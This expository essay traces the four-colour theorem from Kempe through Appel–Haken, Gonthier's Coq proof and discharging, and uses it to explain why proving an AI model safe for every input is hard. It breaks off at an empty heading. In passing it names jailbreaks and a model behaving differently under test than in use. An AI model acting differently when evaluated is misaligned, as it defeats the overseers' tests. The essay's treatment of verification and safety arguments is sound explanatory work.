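# Trusting a machine-checked proof that no counterexample exists: the four-colour theorem and AI safety arguments

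## What does it mean to prove that no counterexample exists?

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 by splitting the problem into a very large number of cases and having a computer work through them. It was the first major theorem to be proved this way. Nobody could check the cases by hand, and many mathematicians were uneasy about accepting the result. That unease has mostly gone, because other mathematicians found a simpler proof and later used a general-purpose proof-checking program to check a whole proof of the theorem.

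AI developers now face a problem that looks similar. They want to show that a model will never do certain dangerous things, and AI systems can write arguments far longer than anyone will read. Whether a checking program can make such arguments trustworthy depends on exactly what it checks, which is easiest to see with map colouring.

### The theorem, stated exactly

The four-colour theorem covers only maps in which each region is a single piece. Countries in an atlas can lie in several pieces, as the United States does with Alaska, and if each country must be one colour throughout, four colours may not be enough. For example, if four countries all border one another, and a fifth country has two pieces that between them border all four, the fifth country needs a fifth colour.

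The theorem also requires that regions touching only at a corner not count as neighbours. If they did count, and a large square were cut into four smaller squares meeting at the centre, all four would be neighbours of one another and need different colours, and the area outside the large square would need a fifth. A pie cut into a hundred slices would need a hundred colours for the same reason.

The example of the squares comes from Georges Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, his report on the version he completed at Microsoft Research in 2005. He had to state these conditions without relying on the reader's good sense. A *planar map* is a set of non-overlapping subsets of the plane, called *regions*. A map is *simple* if every region is connected (in one piece) and open (excluding its border). A *corner* is a point that lies in or on the border of at least three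 regions. Two regions are *adjacent* if, with their borders included, they share a point that is not a corner. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour the regions of any simple planar map so that adjacent regions have different colours.

Most mathematicians work with a version of the theorem that uses dots and lines instead of areas. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Robin Thomas picks a capital in each country and joins the capitals of neighbouring countries by a line. The result is a plane graph, a set of dots and lines in which no two lines cross. The task is to colour the dots so that no line has the same colour at both ends.

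### Why colouring more maps does not settle it

The four-colour theorem is a universal claim, one of the form "every X has property P". A counterexample is an X that lacks P, and a single one makes the claim false.

Augustus De Morgan, the London mathematician who first heard the question from a student in 1852, wanted a counterexample. In a letter that MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* reproduces, he asked his colleague William Rowan Hamilton, "cannot a necessity for five or more be invented". A drawing of one map that needed five or more colours would have settled the question.

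Nobody found a map that needed five colours, but this did not prove that none existed. To show that a particular map needs only four, one colours it and checks that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Showing that a map needs five is harder, because a map with *n* regions has 4ⁿ possible colourings in four colours, and every one of them has to fail. For 25 regions that is about 10¹⁵ colourings, which a computer could check given enough time. But there are infinitely many maps, so however many are coloured successfully, infinitely many remain unchecked.

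In 1922 Philip Franklin proved that four colours are enough for every map of up to 25 regions, which is better than checking a sample of maps. Others raised the limit to 27, 35 and 39, and by 1976 it had reached 95, according to MacTutor. Each result set a minimum size for any counterexample, so by then a map that needed five colours would have had to have at least 96 regions. But infinitely many maps remained above each limit, so raising it step by step could never have proved the theorem for all maps.

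A long failure to find a counterexample is some evidence that none exists, and in 1970 it would have been sensible to bet on four colours. But this evidence is weaker than it feels, because people try small and regular cases first, and exceptions can be large or odd. A single awkward example does sometimes settle an open question in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 of them, about a fifth, as counterexamples.

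An argument proves a universal claim by covering all the cases together. Appel and Haken assume that a smallest counterexample exists and derive a contradiction.

### From 1852 to 2026

These are the main dates, following Rutherford (2026), in *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty*, for all but the last:

- **1852.** Francis Guthrie, colouring the counties of England, notices that four colours seem to suffice. His brother takes the question to De Morgan.
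- **1879.** Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, publishes a proof.
- **1890.** Percy Heawood publishes a map on which Kempe's method of recolouring breaks down. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map too, so it refutes a step in the proof and leaves the conjecture standing.
- **1976.** Appel and Haken announce their proof, which took about 1,200 hours of computer time.
- **1997.** Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas publish a simpler proof, which also relies on a computer.
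- **2005.** Gonthier completes a proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step.
- **2026.** AI systems prove a run of famous conjectures, often with a version that a program can check. In November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, in the language of a checker called Lean, as Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts.

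The Riemann hypothesis is also a claim that no exception exists. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and a single such point in the wrong place would refute it.

### Proofs that a program can check

Kempe's error went unnoticed for eleven years after publication. Mathematicians ordinarily write proofs for other people, so they skip steps that look obvious and rely on pictures, but a false step can look obvious too.

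Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as a proof in a precise artificial language that admits only a fixed set of steps. For example, if earlier lines contain "A" and "if A then B", the next line may be "B". To check a formal proof, a program compares each line with the list of permitted steps. This requires no knowledge of maps, and fatigue does not affect it. The drawback is length, because a person or program must write out every step, including those a human reader would accept without seeing them.

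Proof assistants, such as Coq (now renamed Rocq) and Lean, are programs for writing and checking such proofs. They are large programs, with an editor, libraries and search tools that fill in routine steps, and large programs have bugs. Their designers therefore let only one small part, the kernel, accept a proof. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's inner workings, explains that the kernel contains the minimum machinery needed to build and check statements in Lean's logic. The search tools can then be elaborate and unreliable, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. Lean's kernel is also small enough that outside programmers can write their own version and run the same proof through both. Even a small kernel can have bugs, and Breitner describes a short spike in 2026 in the number that people found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, once AI models had become good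 at finding them.

The kernel needs to be told what the proof is supposed to prove. For that somebody has to write a specification, a precise statement of the property in question. Gonthier's specification of the four-colour theorem ends in this line:

`forall m : map R, simple_map m -> map_colorable 4 m`

In English, the theorem is that four colours suffice for every simple map in the plane. Computer programs can have specifications too. A program that sorts a list should return the same items in ascending order. If the specification omits "the same items", a program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. One can then give a flawless proof that this useless program is correct by that specification.

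The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a checked result to mean what people take it to mean. Gonthier lists the processor, the operating system, Coq itself and the compiler that translated Coq into machine code. He defends trusting them on the grounds that none was built for the four-colour theorem and that other users test them every day on unrelated work. A reader also has to trust, or preferably read, the definitions behind the final statement. In his version these take about 30 lines for maps and their regions and about 200 for the real numbers, which together make up less than half a percent of the whole. The remaining 60,000 or so lines, he writes, "can be read for insight or even entertainment", but nobody needs to review them for correctness.

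A machine-checked proof may still explain very little. John D. Cook, in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, points out that everyone now accepts the four-colour theorem, but there is still no proof a person could read to understand why it is true. Mathematicians find this disappointing, though people who worry about AI models would be glad to have even a proof that explains so little.

### "This model never does X"

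A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The weights come from training and are not chosen by a programmer. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a huge number of times.

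A large language model is a network of this kind with billions of weights or more. Software cuts a text into short pieces called tokens and turns them into numbers, and the network computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An engineer who has the weights can look up every one, so the function is as definite a mathematical object as any map. But the engineer has no description of what the weights are for.

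A safety argument is a claim, with reasons, that a model will not cause some harm under stated conditions. (Its fuller and more structured form, with evidence attached, is a safety case.) A developer might argue, for instance, that a model running in the company's chat service with the filters switched on will not give anyone usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Write *f* for the model together with its filters. The claim is then:

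For every input *x* that the conditions allow, *f*(*x*) is not harmful.

The claim that a model gives a harmless output for every input has the same logical form as the theorem that every map can be coloured with four colours. A counterexample to the safety claim is one input that gets a harmful output, which people who search for such inputs call a jailbreak. Their search is like the one De Morgan asked Hamilton to make, for a map that needs more than four colours.

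The software usually picks tokens at random, according to the model's probabilities, so almost any text has some minute chance of appearing. The claim that a model never produces a harmful output is therefore, strictly speaking, false. A careful developer would instead claim that the chance of a harmful output is below some limit for every allowed input, which is still a universal claim.

Testing has nearly the same problem here as it did with maps. If inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and in principle someone could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of just 100 tokens, so no one will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them.

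Tests can better support a more modest claim. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 inputs at random from real use and none leads to harm. If the true rate of harm were one in a thousand, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so the rate is probably lower. This result is useful for judging the risk of accidents in everyday use. It is much less useful when someone is searching for a harmful input, because they do not draw at random, and it is also less useful if the model behaves differently under test than in use. In those cases, people want the universal claim that no input leads to harm.

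### Valid proof, right statement

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, users should distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. A kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little damage, since a false statement has no valid proof and somebody would eventually notice. It is worse to write a statement that is true and provable but weaker than the one people wanted, as with the sorting program that may return nothing.

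Gonthier met this problem on the way to his own result. He recalls in *Formal Proof* that in 2000 he and his colleagues proved that part of the 1997 proof's computer code met its specification, and then had to ask whether the specification was correct. They resolved this by formalising the entire theorem. Coq then checked that the specification was strong enough to yield the theorem, so people no longer had to trust the specification and only had to judge the theorem's own statement. This worked because that statement is about regions and colours, which a reader can compare with what everyone means by a map.

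Nobody has written the formal statement that a proof of an AI model's safety would need to establish. A developer could perhaps prove that a model never prints any of ten thousand forbidden phrases, and every proof-checking kernel might accept the proof, but the model could still give the same instructions in other words.

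## How does the four-colour proof rule out every map?

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and consider one with the fewest regions. Four colours are then enough for every smaller map. Mathematicians call this map a minimal counterexample, and the proof shows that the properties it must have contradict each other, so it cannot exist. Gonthier remarks that this outline has not changed since Kempe's failed proof of 1879.

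### Some vertex has at most five neighbours

In the dot-and-line version of the problem, mathematicians call a dot a *vertex* and a line an *edge*. The *degree* of a vertex is the number of edges that end there, which is the number of neighbours its region has. The edges divide the plane into *faces*, including the unbounded area around the outside.

If a face has more than three sides, one can draw another edge across it. The extra edge allows no new colourings, so a graph that needed five colours still does. One can therefore assume that every face of the minimal counterexample, including the outside one, is a triangle. Such a graph is called a *triangulation*.

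Now count. Euler's formula holds for any plane graph that is in one piece, with V vertices, E edges and F faces:

V − E + F = 2

Rutherford gives a short proof that V − E + F = 2. Removing an edge that lies on a closed loop merges the faces on either side of it, so the number of edges and the number of faces each fall by one, and V − E + F stays the same. Repeating this until no loops remain leaves a tree, which has V − 1 edges and one face, so V − E + F = V − (V − 1) + 1 = 2.

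In a triangulation every face has three edges and every edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E. Putting this into Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6. Each edge has two ends, so the vertex degrees add up to 2E, or 6V − 12. If every vertex had degree six or more, the sum would be at least 6V, so some vertex must have degree five or less, however large the map is.

The sum of the degrees is always twelve less than 6V. Gonthier points out that this is why a football stitched from hexagons and pentagons needs twelve pentagons.

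### Kempe's argument, and where it goes wrong

A minimal counterexample has no vertex of degree three or less. If it had such a vertex *u*, removing *u* would leave a smaller graph, which would have a four-colouring because the counterexample is minimal. The neighbours of *u* would use at most three colours, leaving one for *u*, so the whole graph would have a four-colouring and would not be a counterexample.

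If *u* has degree four, its neighbours may use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in clockwise order. Kempe's idea was to recolour the rest of the graph until a colour came free for *u*. The red neighbour and every vertex connected to it by a path of only red and green vertices form what is now called a *Kempe chain*. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never gives two adjacent vertices the same colour, because any vertex that touches the chain without belonging to it is blue or yellow.

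If the green neighbour of *u* is not in the chain, the swap turns the red neighbour green and leaves the green one alone, so red is free for *u*. If it is in the chain, a path of red and green vertices runs from the red neighbour to the green one. Together with *u*, this path forms a closed loop with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. A chain of blue and yellow vertices cannot cross the loop, because the graph is drawn in the plane without crossing edges. Swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain therefore leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged and frees blue for *u*. In both cases *u* can be coloured, so a minimal counterexample has no vertex of degree four either.

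In the remaining case, *u* has degree five. If all four colours appear around *u*, one of them appears twice. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green, yellow and blue, in clockwise order, with B₁ the blue neighbour between red and green and B₂ the one between yellow and red. If the red neighbour's red–green chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, or its red–yellow chain doesn't reach the yellow neighbour, swapping the colours on that chain frees red as before. The difficult case is when both chains reach those neighbours.

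Then there are two loops through *u*. The red–green loop separates B₁ from the yellow neighbour, so swapping blue and yellow in B₁'s chain turns B₁ yellow without changing the yellow neighbour. The red–yellow loop separates B₂ from the green neighbour, so swapping blue and green in B₂'s chain turns B₂ green without changing the green neighbour. Kempe made both swaps and concluded that blue was free for *u*.

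Each swap is valid if made alone. But both loops contain red vertices, and they can cross at one. Part of the red–yellow loop then lies on B₁'s side of the red–green loop, where B₁'s blue–yellow chain may include some of its yellow vertices. If so, the first swap turns those vertices blue and breaks the red–yellow loop, which was all that kept B₂'s blue–green chain from reaching the green neighbour. If the chain now reaches that neighbour, the second swap turns B₂ green and the green neighbour blue, so *u* still has a blue neighbour.

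Kempe announced his proof in *Nature* on 17 July 1879. According to MacTutor, a reader named Story made some simplifications to the paper before publication. Heawood found the error in the proof, but he also saw that Kempe's method does prove that five colours are enough for every map (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). With five colours, a vertex of degree five is only a problem when its neighbours all have different colours. In that case one swap is enough, which avoids the risk of a second swap going wrong.

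### Looking at more than one vertex

After Heawood, mathematicians knew that a minimal counterexample had no vertices of degree four or less and at least one of degree five. They could not show that a vertex of degree five was impossible. A lone vertex and its five neighbours seemed too small a piece of the map to yield a contradiction, so mathematicians looked at larger pieces.

A *configuration* is a connected patch of a triangulation, together with each vertex's degree in the whole graph. The degrees determine how many edges lead out of the patch. The *ring* is the closed loop of vertices immediately around the patch. For a single vertex of degree five, the ring is its five neighbours. A configuration is *reducible* if it cannot occur in a minimal counterexample. Kempe had in effect shown that single vertices of degree three and four are reducible.

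George Birkhoff treated such patches systematically in 1913. He showed that a minimal counterexample contains almost no short loops with vertices on both sides. The argument is easy for a loop of three vertices. The loop with its inside is a smaller graph, and so is the loop with its outside, so each has a four-colouring. The three loop vertices are all neighbours, so they have three different colours in each colouring. Renaming the colours in one colouring makes the loops match, and the two halves then fit together into a four-colouring of the whole. Birkhoff used Kempe's swaps to extend this to loops of four and five. The one exception is a loop of five around a single vertex, the case Kempe got wrong.

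Every vertex of a minimal counterexample is therefore surrounded by two separate closed loops, the first formed by its neighbours and the second by their neighbours. Graph theorists call such a triangulation *internally 6-connected*. This structure makes it possible to list the arrangements that can surround a vertex.

### The Birkhoff diamond by hand

The best-known reducible configuration is one that Birkhoff found, four vertices of degree five arranged as two triangles with a common edge. Call the vertices at the tips A and C, and the two in the middle B and D. The ring has six vertices, v₁ to v₆ in order, and they connect to the diamond like this:

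| Vertex | Neighbours in the diamond | Neighbours in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| A (tip) | B, D | v₆, v₁, v₂ |
| B (middle) | A, C, D | v₂, v₃ |
| C (tip) | B, D | v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| D (middle) | A, B, C | v₅, v₆ |

Suppose a minimal counterexample contains the diamond. Deleting these four vertices leaves a smaller graph, so it has a four-colouring, which gives the ring some pattern of colours. We can't tell which pattern, because we don't know what the rest of the graph looks like. To get a contradiction, the proof has to deal with every pattern the ring could have.

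Thomas works through the pattern 121312, in which v₁ has colour 1, v₂ colour 2, v₃ colour 1, and so on. This colouring does not extend directly to the diamond. A, B and D each touch colours 1 and 2 in the ring, so each needs colour 3 or 4. But they are all neighbours of one another, so they need three different colours.

So we change the pattern with a swap. Outside the diamond, we look at the chain of colours 1 and 4 that contains v₁. There are three possibilities.

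- **The chain contains neither v₃ nor v₅.** Swapping 1 and 4 in it changes only v₁, and the ring becomes 421312.
- **It contains v₅ but not v₃.** The swap changes v₁ and v₅, and the ring becomes 421342.
- **It contains v₃.** Then a path of colours 1 and 4 runs from v₁ to v₃ outside the diamond. Close it into a loop through A and B. This loop separates v₂ from v₄, v₅ and v₆, so the chain of colours 2 and 3 that contains v₂ includes no other ring vertex. Swap 2 and 3 in that chain instead, and the ring becomes 131312.

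The diamond fits into each of the three new rings:

| Ring, v₁ to v₆ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 421312 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 421342 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 131312 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

So whatever the rest of the graph looks like, a colouring with the ring pattern 121312 leads to a four-colouring of the whole minimal counterexample. This is a contradiction, because a counterexample by definition has no four-colouring.

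A ring of six has 31 colour patterns, if we ignore which colour is which. Wilson reports that 16 of them extend directly to the diamond, and swaps turn each of the other 15 into one that does. Some of the 15 only lead to another bad pattern, so that pattern has to be dealt with first. Dealing with all 31 shows that the diamond is reducible.

The argument depends on the outside of the ring only through which ring vertices the chains connect. The same three possibilities therefore cover an outside with twenty vertices or twenty billion. In the plane, two chains with no colour in common cannot cross, which limits the connections to a finite number of arrangements that a person or a program can check.

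### D-reducible and C-reducible

Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who took up the problem around 1935, called a configuration *D-reducible* if one can delete the patch and show that every pattern on the ring either extends to the patch or can be changed by swaps into one that does.

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program carries out this test. The program lists the ring patterns and marks those that extend directly. It then marks each remaining pattern for which some swap must lead to a marked pattern, however the chains connect outside. It repeats this step until a round marks nothing new. The configuration is D-reducible if every pattern is then marked, and not otherwise. The configurations in the paper's proof need up to 25 swaps in succession.

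Deleting the patch can leave more patterns to check than necessary. Any smaller graph has a four-colouring, so the patch can instead be replaced with something smaller. For example, one can shrink a few edges of the patch and its surroundings to nothing, merging the vertices at their ends. Merged vertices must share a colour, so fewer patterns can appear on the ring, and only those need checking. A configuration that this method rules out is *C-reducible*. For instance, the diamond becomes a C-reducible configuration with a ring of eight if its two middle vertices have degree six instead of five.

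C-reducibility needs more care because merging vertices can leave an edge joining a vertex to itself, which makes the graph impossible to colour. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas limited their 1997 proof to shrinking at most four edges at a time, which kept the check for such edges manageable. According to Inoue and colleagues, John Steinberger avoided C-reducibility altogether by using only D-reducible configurations, but he needed 2,822 of them, compared with 633 configurations in the 1997 proof.

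### Why a ring of 14 needs a computer

The number of patterns roughly triples with each vertex added to the ring. Wilson gives these figures:

| Ring size | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 6 | 31 |
| 8 | 274 |
| 10 | 2,461 |
| 12 | 22,144 |
| 14 | 199,291 |

A patient person can work through 31 patterns in an afternoon. Working through 199,291 takes far longer, because each pattern that does not extend directly needs its own argument about how the chains might connect. According to Gonthier, a longhand proof for one configuration with a ring of 14 would have more than 20 million cases. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working forty hours a week would need five years to check the computer output for one of their harder configurations.

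No complete list of reducible configurations could have been limited to those with rings as small as the diamond's. In the 1960s Edward F. Moore of the University of Wisconsin became very good at drawing maps that contained no known reducible configuration, hoping to find one that needed five colours. One of his maps contains no reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or less, so any complete list must include a configuration with a ring of at least 12.

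Early computers could check only configurations with small rings. Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher, wrote a program for Heesch that confirmed in 1965 that the diamond was D-reducible. On the same machine in Hanover, a ring of 12 could take six hours and a ring of 13 up to 61 hours, while a ring of 14 was too large for it to check. Heesch's 1970 list had about 8,900 configurations with rings of up to 18, and a ring of 18 has more than 16 million patterns.

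In 1971, Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration, with a ring of 14, was D-reducible. Heesch, who was visiting, recognised it as one he had listed as D-reducible, and rumours of a proof spread. Shimamoto asked for a second check, and after 26 hours the computer found that the configuration was not D-reducible. This did not make the four-colour theorem any less likely to be true. When a configuration fails the test, that only leaves open whether a minimal counterexample could contain it, and the proof needs another way to deal with it.

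### Discharging: why the list is complete

Reducible configurations are useful only if a minimal counterexample must contain at least one of them. A list of configurations with this property is called an *unavoidable set*. Heesch's method for finding such sets, which Haken later named *discharging*, is a counting argument based on Euler's formula.

Give each vertex a number, its *charge*, equal to 10 × (6 − degree). A vertex of degree five starts with 10, one of degree six with 0, one of degree seven with −10, one of degree eight with −20, and so on. Since the degrees in a triangulation add up to 6V − 12, the total charge is

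60V − 10 × (6V − 12) = 120

for every triangulation, whatever its size. Now move charge between vertices according to fixed rules. What one vertex loses another gains, so the total is still 120, and at least one vertex must end up with a positive charge. The remaining task is to choose rules under which a vertex can end up positive only if a configuration from the list is nearby.

In 1904, for example, Paul Wernicke proved that a triangulation with no vertex of degree less than five must contain either two neighbouring vertices of degree five or a vertex of degree five next to one of degree six. To prove this by discharging, suppose that such a triangulation contains neither. Every neighbour of a degree-five vertex then has degree seven or more. Let each degree-five vertex send 2 units of charge to each of its five neighbours.

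- A vertex of degree five starts with 10, gives away 10 and ends with 0.
- A vertex of degree six starts with 0, receives nothing and ends with 0.
- A vertex of degree seven starts with −10. To become positive it would need at least six neighbours of degree five. Its seven neighbours form a loop, and if six of them had degree five, two of those would be next to each other, which the assumption forbids. It stays negative.
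- A vertex of degree eight starts with −20 and receives at most 16. Larger degrees are further below zero still.

No vertex ends up with positive charge, yet the total charge is 120, which is a contradiction. So every such triangulation contains at least one of Wernicke's two configurations. *An Introduction to the Discharging Method* (Wu, 2017) credits Wernicke with the first use of the method, while Wilson credits Heesch with inventing it. Either way, Heesch made it into a general tool.

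Wernicke's result did not prove the four-colour theorem, because nobody could show that his two configurations were reducible. With different rules, the same method produces other unavoidable sets, and the aim is to find one whose members are all reducible. Thomas explains that the rules in the 1997 proof start from a simple idea. Each degree-five vertex sends its 10 units, one at a time, to nearby vertices of degree seven or more. A unit goes to an immediate neighbour if that neighbour's degree is high enough, and otherwise to the first such vertex a little further round. If there is no such vertex, many vertices of degree five and six are crowded together, and a reducible configuration lies among them.

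This is almost enough, but it leaves some vertices with a positive charge and no reducible configuration nearby. Robertson and his colleagues found further rules for these by trial and error, and Thomas admits that no geometric intuition lies behind them. That does not weaken the proof, because any rules that conserve charge leave the total at 120, and the team still had to check what happens around a positive vertex.

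Robertson and colleagues did part of this check on paper. They showed that a vertex of degree *d* with no listed configuration nearby receives at most 5 units from each neighbour, so its final charge is at most 10 × (6 − *d*) + 5*d*, or 60 − 5*d*. This is zero for *d* = 12 and negative for anything larger, so a vertex of degree twelve or more can end up positive only if a listed configuration is nearby. A short argument also covers degrees five and six. Degrees seven to eleven are much harder, and the team left those to a computer.

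The hard part still has finitely many cases, because under the rules a vertex's final charge depends only on the vertices at most two steps away. Those vertices can have any degree, but from twelve upwards the exact degree affects neither the charge nor whether a listed configuration is present, so all degrees of twelve or more count as a single case.

One example is the triangulation with twelve vertices, all of degree five, which has the shape of a twenty-sided die. Each vertex starts with 10 units, for a total of 120. Every vertex sends 2 units to each neighbour and receives 2 back, so all twelve end with 10. There should be a listed configuration near each vertex, and any two triangles with a common edge do form one, the Birkhoff diamond.

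The proof is also a method for colouring real maps. A program finds a reducible configuration, replaces it with something smaller, colours the result in the same way, and uses swaps to put the configuration back. In the 1997 version, the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the number of vertices, *n*. Inoue and colleagues reduced this to about *n* log *n* by showing that large areas in which every final charge is zero also contain reducible configurations, so the program can remove many at once. Their proof needed a list of 8,202 configurations, and a computer with 256 cores ran all the checks in a couple of hours.

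### A complete list, and an answer to every case

Robertson and colleagues lay out the logic of their proof in three statements:

1. Every minimal counterexample is an internally 6-connected triangulation.
2. Every internally 6-connected triangulation contains a configuration from the list.
3. No minimal counterexample contains a configuration from the list.

Together these three results rule out a minimal counterexample, and therefore every map that needs five colours. Birkhoff proved the first. The second, unavoidability, shows that the list of cases is complete. The third, reducibility, rules out each case in turn. The discharging argument used to prove unavoidability doesn't involve colours, and the reducibility tests don't depend on the size of the rest of the map, so different people can check the two parts separately with different programs.

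The proof needs both a complete list of configurations and a demonstration that each one is reducible. Kempe's list was complete, since every triangulation has a vertex of degree five or less, but he failed to show that one case on it was reducible. By the early 1970s Heesch and Dürre had confirmed more than a thousand D-reducible configurations, but a minimal counterexample could still have avoided all of them. Heesch had believed since the 1940s that one should look for a complete list and reducible cases together. Haken, who had heard Heesch lecture in Kiel as a student in 1948, later worked with Appel, mostly on completeness. They adjusted the discharging rules until the resulting configurations looked likely to be reducible and had rings of 14 or fewer vertices, and tested them by computer.

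The completeness of the list of reducible configurations comes from the total of 120, which Euler's formula guarantees for every triangulation of the plane. Adding more configurations or rerunning the reducibility tests cannot show that the list is complete. If a case were missing, every test could still succeed and the theorem would remain unproved.

This guarantee depends on the surface. On a doughnut, the corresponding formula for triangulations is V − E + F = 0, and the total charge is 0 instead of 120. No vertex has to end up with a positive charge, so the argument doesn't show that any configuration on the list must appear. Four colours are not enough on a doughnut, because one can divide its surface into seven regions that all border one another.

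## Why was the 1976 proof doubted?

Appel and Haken showed, mostly by hand, that their list of configurations was complete, and used a computer to show that every configuration on it was reducible. Mathematicians doubted the proof because nobody could check the computer's part by hand, and nobody had independently checked all of the hand-written part, although in principle someone could. They also complained that the proof didn't explain why four colours are enough, but a correct proof can be unenlightening, so this was not a reason to doubt the theorem.

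### What Appel, Haken and Koch published

The proof came out in December 1977 as two papers in the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*. Appel and Haken wrote the first, on discharging. They wrote the second, which lists the configurations, with John Koch, a graduate student who had devised a fast test for reducibility. A supplement came on microfiche, sheets of film with tiny photographs of pages. Thomas quotes Appel and Haken's 1986 inventory of the proof: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 microfiche pages with more diagrams and thousands of checks of claims made in the proof's 24 lemmas, or intermediate results. Readers also had to trust the results of about 1,200 hours of computing.

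There was so much hand work partly because of a late change of plan. According to Wilson, Appel and Haken had been improving a discharging program since late 1972. Towards the end of 1975 they noticed that charge from degree-five vertices kept getting stuck behind barriers of degree-six vertices, and they wanted to let it jump over them. Rewriting the program would have been extremely laborious, so they carried out the final version of the discharging procedure by hand, which also let them adjust rules as needed. They ended up with 487 rules and examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged vertices. They tested doubtful configurations by computer immediately. If the computer had not shown a configuration to be reducible within 90 minutes, or 30 on a faster machine, they replaced it with others.

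Accounts of the proof give different numbers of configurations, partly because Appel and Haken kept shortening the list. Their preprint listed some configurations twice and included others that contained a smaller one on the list. Any map that contains the larger configuration also contains the smaller, so they could drop the larger. Wilson gives counts for three versions of the list, Thomas gives a fourth number, and Duede and Davey give a fifth in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*.

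| Configurations | Version | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,936 | Preprint of July 1976 | Wilson |
| 1,834 | Not stated | Duede and Davey |
| 1,482 | Journal papers of 1977 | Wilson |
| 1,476 | Not stated | Thomas |
| 1,405 | A later reduction | Wilson |

The figure of 1,834 probably comes from between the preprint and the journal version, and 1,476 from after the journal version, judging by their size. Wilson and Thomas both give 487 discharging rules. Robertson and colleagues, including Thomas, had earlier written "300+", which loosely describes 487 and need not refer to another version.

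### Eight hundred mistakes

In late June 1976 Appel wrote on a blackboard in the department that four colours seemed to be enough, subject to careful checking. He was due to leave for France in late July, so he and Haken had five weeks to check the proof, and they enlisted two of their children to help. Appel's teenage daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them misprints. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days.

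Haken was struck by how little damage the mistakes had done. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could easily replace it with others, so they felt they had many thousands of proofs, not just one. This is a good reason to expect that people can repair a mistake once they find it, but a weaker reason to think that no mistakes remain.

Appel and Haken wanted the journal to choose the most competent critics as referees. Frank Allaire, who had better reducibility methods than theirs and was close to a proof of his own, refereed the computer part, and Jean Mayer refereed the discharging. Appel spent much of his sabbatical in Montpellier going through the proof with Mayer step by step. Few papers are read so closely, but Mayer's check was not independent, because Appel was there to answer his questions.

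### Which half people distrusted

When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, the audience in a packed lecture hall applauded politely. According to a report that Wilson quotes, one mathematician after another was uneasy about the thousand hours of computing and suggested, or perhaps hoped, that there was an error in the printouts. A tribute to Kenneth Appel on experimentalmath.info describes another objection, that "the computer says" is no better a reason to believe a theorem than the word of a great mathematician like John von Neumann.

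Others doubted the work done by hand. In *Graph Coloring and Machine Proofs in Computer Science, 1977-2017*, Andrew Appel, Kenneth Appel's son, repeats a story about a lecture that Haken's son Armin gave at Berkeley. At the end, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation. The computer did get most of the attention at Toronto, but Paulson (2023) goes too far in *When is a computer proof a proof?* by writing that nobody seemed bothered about errors in the hand-checked cases.

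Robertson and colleagues later sided with the under-forties. They wrote that relying on a computer "may be a necessary evil", but found it "more disturbing" that, as far as they knew, nobody had made a complete independent check of the hand part. They pointed out that the four-colour problem had a history of incorrect proofs. In 1993 they tried to read Appel and Haken's proof but gave up after a week.

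Anyone checking reducibility would have had to type in descriptions of some 1,400 graphs and write a good deal of code. This was tedious but well defined, and several groups had already written such programs. To check completeness, they would have had to follow hundreds of rules through thousands of drawings. Some configurations also reached so far from the starting vertex that they could wrap around the map and meet themselves, so two vertices in a drawing might be the same vertex in the map.

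People are also bad at checking so many drawings. Ted Swart, who was working with Allaire on a rival proof, remarked that human attention wanders and that computers do not get tired. A program with a bug can give the same wrong answer every time, but someone else can write a second program and compare the results. This is much easier than finding a second person to read all the drawings.

### What Schmidt found

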